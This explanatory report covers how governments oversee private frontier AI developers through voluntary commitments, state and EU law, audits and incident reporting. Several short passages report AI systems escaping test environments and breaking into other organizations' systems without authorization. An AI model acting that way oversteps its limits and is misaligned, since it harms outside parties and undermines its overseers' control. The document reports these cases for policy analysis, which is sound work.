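# Government oversight of privately run AI research, and the limits of voluntary compliance

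## Why governments watch AI research they do not own

Governments oversee AI research by learning what private developers are building and pressing them to build it safely. This oversight mainly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of AI capability when they are built. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) in the United States, and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. A watchdog is a public body that monitors these companies and presses them on safety without owning or running their work.

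What counts as "at or near the highest level" keeps changing, which is awkward for a law, since a company has to know in advance whether the law covers it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses computing power instead, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The federal executive order of June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A model can therefore be "frontier" under California law but not under the federal order, and outsiders cannot check the federal classification.

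### Why the research is in private hands

Governments watch AI research they do not own, rather than run it themselves, mostly because of the cost. Nvidia, which makes the processors that most AI companies train on, reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion in May 2026, $75.2 billion of it from data centers, according to Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026). That figure is one supplier's sales to all its customers, not the cost of any single model, but it gives an idea of the spending a public laboratory would have to compete with. Even a leading developer can run short of computing capacity. Channel 8's *Anthropic Strikes AI Computing Deal With SpaceX Amid Intensifying Industry Race* reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the full capacity of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which reportedly holds more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, from SpaceX, a competitor. By contrast, the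 US government's own testing institute started with about $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

Federal policy also favors light regulation of AI companies. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Donald Trump attributed America's lead to the talent of its AI industry and to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In September, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The government is also a customer, and has come to rely on the products of the companies it watches. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia,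 Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the firms with Pentagon agreements covering their AI models.

### Three reasons to watch at all

In a market economy, governments leave companies alone by default, so anyone who wants oversight has to justify it. Economists give three standard justifications, and all three apply to AI.

Private AI research can harm people outside the company doing it. A company that sells a bad product usually loses money because customers leave or sue, but this incentive to be careful is weaker when the injured party never dealt with the company. In 2026, for instance, an OpenAI system acting autonomously breached Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI now faces a class action over it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Courts can make a developer pay afterwards, but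 only if someone can establish which law applies, and Anthropic told prospective investors that this is unclear for chatbot harms. Damages may also be inadequate when the harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it has and money cannot reverse a death. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

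The company also holds information that nobody else has. OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face breach, but the public learned of this in September 2026, when The New York Times reported on internal emails. Outsiders know least about internal use, when a developer runs a model inside the company before release or without releasing it, because no customer or outside researcher has used the model yet. Voluntary publication gives outsiders some of this information, but not all of it. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety policies, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

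Finally, competition can put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers are about to release models, and each would rather spend another month testing. If only one waits, it loses customers, and the public gains little because the rival's equally risky model is already out. Both might accept a delay that applied to both, but neither will delay alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their request is testimony and does not measure how much testing competition has cut. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the premise, seeing "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Still, the signers' request is harder to dismiss than the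 same request from a rival industry, because they work for the companies that would have to slow down.

These reasons call for different remedies. Liability can address harm to outsiders when a court can trace it. Secrecy calls for reports and tests, but these do not stop a company from racing openly. Competition requires a measure that binds every developer at once, so a promise that any developer may drop is weakest there.

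### Five arrangements

A government that accepts some or all of this can arrange its relations with developers in roughly five ways, which differ in what they let the government see, demand and stop.

| Arrangement | What the government can see | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving it to the market | What companies choose to publish, and what comes out in the press or in court | Nothing specific to AI; general law on fraud, hacking and injury applies | Conduct that breaks general law, usually after the harm |
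| Watching and publishing | The same, plus the results of its own tests on models anyone can obtain | Nothing; it can ask, and publish what it finds | Nothing beyond general law |
| Voluntary commitments with testing | Unreleased models and reports that companies agree to share | What a company has promised, with no legal means to insist | Nothing beyond general law, unless the company agrees to wait |
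| Duties in law | Reports the law requires and, in the EU, the model itself | Documents, incident reports and, in the EU, corrective measures, with penalties behind them | Varies: the EU can seek a model's withdrawal in serious cases; California's act has no approval step before release |
| Licensing or public ownership | Whatever a license application must contain; under ownership, everything | Any condition the license or the owner sets | Training or release, before it starts |

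Real governments mix these approaches. US officials assessed GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai had released for anyone to download, and published the results without needing an agreement with the company. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, combined with testing, to oversee American developers. The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026 and which Trump called "morally binding". The law firm Jenner & Block described the weak point of such a regime in *New AI Executive Order*, writing that companies "can choose when and how to engage" with the government's review. The firm also saw that developers face pressure even without a law, since one that skipped testing could be criticised if its model later did damage.

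The European Union has gone furthest in imposing legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require fixes and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California requires less. Large developers there must publish and follow a safety framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model, but they do not need permission to release it.

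A license would leave the research with the company but make it wait for the government's consent, while public ownership would move the research into the state. None of these governments has adopted either approach for frontier models in general, and the June 2026 order explicitly states that its testing provisions do not authorize a mandatory licensing scheme.

### The watchdog's four jobs

Under any arrangement, an oversight body has four jobs: learning what happens inside the companies, setting expectations, checking whether the companies meet them, and responding when they do not.

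Governments depend on reports to learn about private AI research. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governments set expectations by writing down what a careful developer does, so that they can hold companies to it. The EU does this partly through codes of practice that its officials draft with developers and scientists. Governments check a company's account by comparing it with evidence that somebody else has gathered. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that in the EU these checks can extend to a model's source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

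The arrangements differ most in how officials respond to problems. EU officials have said that they prefer to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", but they can use formal powers if talking fails. In Washington, the leaders of the White House task force on AI warned companies in October 2026 that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that same week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It is hard to tell from this what the task force would do if a company ignored the warning. Weakness in one job also affects the others, because a watchdog that cannot check a company's version of events has to base its response on that version.

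### Who does the watching

No single body does all four jobs for every developer. These are the main ones:

- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US Commerce Department center that tests models by agreement with developers, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the account in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it is also industry's main point of contact in the government.
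- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that likewise tests frontier models by agreement, and it has run joint tests with its American counterpart.
- The EU AI Office sits inside the European Commission and has sole authority to enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. It has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but they are spread over six units, and several of those promote AI or its uses instead of policing it.
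- The SI Force, short for Super Intelligence Force, is the White House task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor and the defense undersecretary Emil Michael. Michael is to build a system through which companies give early warning of breaches and hacks.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Civil penalties are a matter for the state's attorney general, as Brookings explains.
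- New York is adding an office inside its Department of Financial Services with power to write rules for frontier developers, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### From July 2023 to December 2026

Federal policy changed direction under Trump, who scrapped his predecessor's AI order on returning to office and, sixteen months later, signed one that asks developers for early access to their models. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the situation had changed in between with the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Europe and the two states kept legislating throughout.

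- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: The United States and Britain announce AI safety institutes around the first AI Safety Summit, in England.
- 24 January 2024: The European Commission establishes the EU AI Office, a date given in OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).
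- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, and OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day back in office.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renames the US institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk pointed out.
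- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties begin to apply to newly released general-purpose models, a year before the AI Office can enforce them.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI regulation; days later Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a sequence that the law firm Jones Walker noted.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.
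- May 2026: More large technology companies agree to share models with the US government for national security reasons.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to covered frontier models.
- 2 August 2026: The EU AI Office gains its powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the accord. The same day Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, which explains CAISSI's present name.
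- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the SI Force, with Clayton and Ferguson at its head, in the account of Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
- 15 October 2026: The SI Force adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day window, and commissions a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 3 December 2026: The task force and the six companies agree on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors, as relayed in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

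## Voluntary commitments: what they promise and how far they have been kept

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government without being legally required to make or keep it. American frontier developers have made three main sets: eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House accord of September 2026.

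It is hard to find out whether a company has kept such a promise, in large part because of the wording. A promise to take safety seriously, for example, is too vague for anyone to show that the company broke it. A promise that outsiders can check has six parts: who acts, what they do, by when, what evidence they show, who checks it, and what follows a breach. An ordinary lease has all six. The tenant pays a stated rent on the first of the month, a bank statement shows the payment, the landlord checks it, and a tenant who stops paying eventually loses the apartment.

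### The eight White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, went through the text line by line. In short, the companies promised to:

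- attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone who copies them run the model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, for instance through bug bounties;
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
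- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
- do research on the risks AI poses to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easy to judge, such as running a bug bounty. Others are nearly meaningless as tests of behavior. For example, the promise about risks to society includes "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues doubted that companies and the public would ever interpret such phrases the same way.

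The text was also inconsistent about which models it covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. Read literally, it placed no obligations on a company releasing a model slightly weaker than the best one available. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which closed that gap for companies behind the leaders. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments, so on paper they still stand.

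The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises, and it did not ask the companies to show how they had carried out each one.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments collected the next set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Some were from outside the United States, such as Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework, its own policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

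This improved on the White House text because it gave outsiders a date and something to look for. The signatories also made the strongest promise in the three texts, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can withhold commercially sensitive details. The companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in scrutiny.

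### The accord of September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord and was its chief author, and he runs Meta, one of the companies that have to keep it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft around before the executives had lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang helped gather support, and he and administration officials reportedly contributed to the text.

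The commitments fit on one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
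2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents clearly prompted the line about hacking. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The accord allows for the four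 layers to become law later, but the signatories committed to them either way.

Six companies signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Chief executives Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed in 2023 and again in Seoul, so the newest promise covers fewer of the big American developers than the earlier ones.

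Trump called the accord "morally binding", but only morally, so a court cannot enforce it. The text contains no penalty, though a company that breaks it risks its reputation and the president's goodwill. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also floated a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg, who had drafted it, also used the word "start".

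The accord had no dates in September either. The companies and the SI Force set some dates on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. The right-hand column below adds what each step leaves open.

| Due | What each company promised | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can stop anything |
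| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and when the work ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How distant the roadmap's own dates may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying | Whether the meeting has to happen |

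These dates are an improvement because on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But most of the steps are preparatory, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone has tested a control.

### Scoring the three texts

The next table scores each of the three texts on the six parts of a checkable promise, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". The accord's column includes the December deadlines.

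| Part | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Yes: 16 named companies | Yes: 20 named companies | Yes: six named companies |
| What they do | Partly: a bug bounty is concrete, "protecting children" is not | Partly: publish a framework, with thresholds of the company's choosing | Partly: four layers of control, but no definition of "robust" |
| By when | Partly: an immediate start, with no dates for finishing | Yes: a framework by the February 2025 summit | Partly: dates for setting up the layers, none for a finished audit |
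| What evidence | Partly: public reports on models, nothing for the other promises | Partly: the framework itself, but companies may withhold details of how they apply it | Partly: a public roadmap, while audit reports go to the board |
| Who checks | No | No | Partly: an auditor the company picks, and its own board |
| What follows a breach | No | No | No |
| Total out of six | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

Another reader might fill in a cell or two differently, but would struggle to justify a yes in the row on breaches. The most interesting change is in the row above, where the accord is the only one of the three under which someone other than the company's management is supposed to look at the controls. The company pays that person, which may limit their independence.

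To see how much the wording matters, take the promise to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December. A company could keep it by signing a contract that day with a consultancy it already uses, for a two-week review of one control on one older model, and never telling anyone the result. Here is a version that an outsider could check:

> By 31 December 2026 the company signs a contract with an audit firm that owns no shares in it and sells it no other services. The firm tests whether the company's safety controls work on its most capable model, including any model that only its own staff use. By 7 January 2027 the company publishes the firm's name and the scope of the contract. By 30 June 2027 the firm publishes its conclusions and sends its full report to CAISSI, which announces whether the company has met these terms. The company releases no new frontier model until it has met them.

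Anyone could check the January step online. Checking the June step requires CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, because only someone who has read the full report can tell whether the firm examined the right model. The restriction on "other services" exists because a firm that also earns consulting fees from a client has more to lose by upsetting that client.

Companies would fight the final sentence hardest. A milder version would have the SI Force publish a list of companies that missed the date, and even that would be more than the accord has now. Precise commitments may also be harder to agree on. Zuckerberg's draft went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, which probably would not have happened if it had included a ban on releases. Exact wording can also encourage companies to meet the letter of a promise while missing its purpose, as any target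 can.

### What Wang and colleagues measured

There has been no official check on the 2023 commitments, so the best evidence on whether companies kept them comes from academics. Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text. They then judged whether public documents showed that each of the 16 companies had done what each phrase describes, and scored each of the 480 judgments 1 for yes or 0 for no.

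The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool, whose results they then read. Two of them scored every item separately, giving a source and a supporting quotation for each score. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 percent. The whole team discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If two careful readers with the same instructions disagree on a quarter of the items, a company has plenty of room to interpret a promise in its own favour.

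The average score in the paper's results was 53.3 percent (the abstract gives 54 percent). OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The differences between commitments are more revealing than the ranking:

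- On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, Meta and Nvidia among them, and nobody scored full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each. Only Anthropic had published anything about a program to detect insiders who might steal the weights.
- On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the average was 34.4 percent, and eight companies scored zero. The researchers found this odd, because a bounty only works if people know about it.
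- On sharing information with the government, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, for their agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI) test their models.
- On reporting what their models can do, all 16 companies got the point. This is also what a marketing department would want to publish anyway.
- On helping citizens understand AI, no company did.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had well over a year to publish documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better because the commitments suited its business better, not because it had two extra months.

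The 53.3 percent average needs careful reading because the White House put the same eight promises to companies that do very different things. Salesforce and Palantir, for example, are mainly software firms. A company that makes no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking because it had nothing to watermark, and the average for that commitment was 92.2 percent. But a company that largely doesn't develop models got a zero for protecting model weights if it had published nothing on the subject. The overall average therefore combines broken promises with promises that didn't fit the company's business, and these two scoring rules push it in opposite directions. For anyone worried about frontier models, the scores of the six Forum members are more useful.

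### What public disclosure can show

A score of zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept the promise, though it may have done so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and they have decent reasons to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of their defenses would help anyone trying to steal the weights. The public therefore cannot tell from the 17 percent figure whether most companies guard their weights. Secrecy explains only part of the result, however, because at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights without, as far as anyone knows, revealing much about its defenses.

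The scores can also overstate what companies have done. A point shows only that a company wrote something down, and the researchers deliberately set a low standard. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also have some control over their scores because they decide what to publish.

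In mid-2024, a year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* checked several of the promises with independent researchers. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the models themselves, and Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety efforts, said these programs still arguably complied because the promise was so vague. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the 2023 text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

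OpenAI satisfied every red-teaming indicator in the study by Wang and colleagues, but according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cited, it squeezed internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. One anonymous account is not proof, and the company did do the testing. But no document-based score could have detected the rush, because hurried and careful testing can produce the same kind of published report.

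Neither study shows whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic might have red-teamed their models just as much without the White House commitments. Finding out would require knowing what the companies were doing before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, stating what they did for each commitment and whether it was new. None of the three sets of promises includes this step.

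### The record since 2024

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in December 2025 that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. The deadline had passed ten months earlier. The twelve include all six companies that later signed the accord. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said that a full version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August.

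A count of frameworks is better evidence than most of what exists for the 2023 promises, because outsiders can read the frameworks and argue about them. But the count doesn't show whether a company follows its framework when a launch date is close.

Other scorecards grade the companies on safety in general, not on whether they kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers for an index it released in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest mark, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the three Chinese developers in the group all scored in the D range. The ranking resembles the one Wang and colleagues produced from older evidence by a different method, which makes it more believable that the leaders do more than the rest. The grades, however, depend on how demanding the panel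 was, and an organization that wants AI development to slow down may well choose demanding graders.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two companies in both rankings, were also the two whose models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. This doesn't show that they broke the 2023 commitments. Several of the incidents happened during the kind of safety testing they had promised to do, and their record may look worse partly because they disclose more. But OpenAI's 83 percent score was a poor guide to how safe it was. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

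### When companies rewrite their own promises

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Safety frameworks are meant to change, since the science of testing models is new and a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless by 2026. But a company feels the most pressure to loosen a rule just when the rule is about to work against its interests, and outsiders have a hard time telling whether a revision fixes a flaw in the rule or weakens the commitment.

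Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the most important case. The policy, which dates from September 2023, was the model for many of the frameworks that others published after Seoul. It committed Anthropic to pausing the training or release of more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The new version drops that commitment. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest safeguards in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

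The company's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments and rivals to adopt similar rules, but this mostly had not happened. It also argued that tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

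Critics accepted some of this but still disliked the result. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the risk reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, dancould build up gradually without ever reaching a point at which anybody has to stop. A more basic objection is that everyone knew in 2023 that competitors might not pause, and the promise to stop was valuable because it did not depend on them. Anthropic withdrew it as its models were becoming much more capable. On the other hand, if the company was never going to pause alone, the public is better off knowing that than relying on a promise the company would not have kept.

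OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its own framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and would announce the change. Each company's clause is understandable on its own, but together they mean that one reckless company could lead several others to lower their standards.

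California's Senate Bill 53 slightly limits how freely companies can depart from their own frameworks. Since January 2026, large developers have had to follow their frameworks while they are in force and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. They can still weaken their commitments if they publish and justify the change.

### The case for voluntary commitments

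Despite this record, the best reason for governments to seek voluntary promises is speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week. The EU's AI Act took years to draft, and the AI Office then had to wait another two years before it could fine a developer. Several generations of frontier models came out in that time. A weak promise may do more good than a strong rule if the rule takes effect only after the models it was written for are obsolete.

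Voluntary measures also give companies flexibility. Companies bound by law tend to organize their safety work around avoiding legal trouble. Wang and colleagues point out that under a voluntary measure, companies can try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with very different laws. This flexibility matters more in a field where nobody yet knows which tests work. A legislature that had fixed a list of required tests in 2023 would probably have chosen some bad ones.

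Voluntary practice also gives lawmakers something to copy. People who spoke to Transformer in 2024 valued the commitments partly because they let officials see a policy in use before deciding whether to require it. Safety frameworks roughly followed this path. Anthropic published one in 2023, companies promised them in Seoul in 2024, and California made large developers publish and follow them in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also includes a framework of this kind. Legislators could read a dozen working examples before writing their own rules, and because companies were already meeting the requirement, they could hardly call it impossible.

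Whether the accord will go the same way depends on how its signatories and the government use it. The 2023 text was explicitly meant to last until regulation took over. The accord says only that writing its steps into law may make sense "over time", and on the day he signed it Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. If that illusion also reduces the pressure on Congress, a voluntary commitment could leave the public worse off than no commitment would.

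The law has so far adopted only some of these promises. California made publishing a framework mandatory and added a requirement to report serious incidents. It did not adopt the boldest promise from Seoul, that a company will not build or release a model whose risks it cannot keep below a threshold. Under California law, that promise binds a company only while the company's own framework includes it, and the company can remove it.

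## How a government learns what happens inside a company

To judge whether a developer is keeping a promise or obeying a law, officials must know what it is doing, and nearly all of that information comes from inside the company. Officials get it from five sources: documents the company publishes, confidential filings, incident reports, employees who speak up, and records they demand.

In the United States, California and New York have written most of the rules. California's are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's are in the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul thought the original RAISE Act was not specific enough, and the amendment brought it into line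 with California's law. Both laws use the 10²⁶-operation threshold and cover a company as soon as it starts training such a model. Both reserve the heavier duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
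|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and follow it | The same |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers, by the day of release; large ones add risk assessments | The same |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the state office has to agree to any other schedule |
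| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovering it | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of safety incidents | None in the act |
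| First yearly summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

### Published frameworks and model reports

Anyone can read a company's safety framework and the transparency report that comes with each new model. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. In the transparency report, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to give basics such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved.

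These documents carry more weight than the blog posts that companies published under the White House commitments, because both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But officials can't easily tell that a statement is false by reading it on a company's website, so they need another source of information.

Companies may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, investigated how SB 53 changed before it became law and counted the right to redact trade secrets among the changes that weakened the bill.

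### Confidential filings

Only officials are meant to see the quarterly summaries on internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. In New York, they will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

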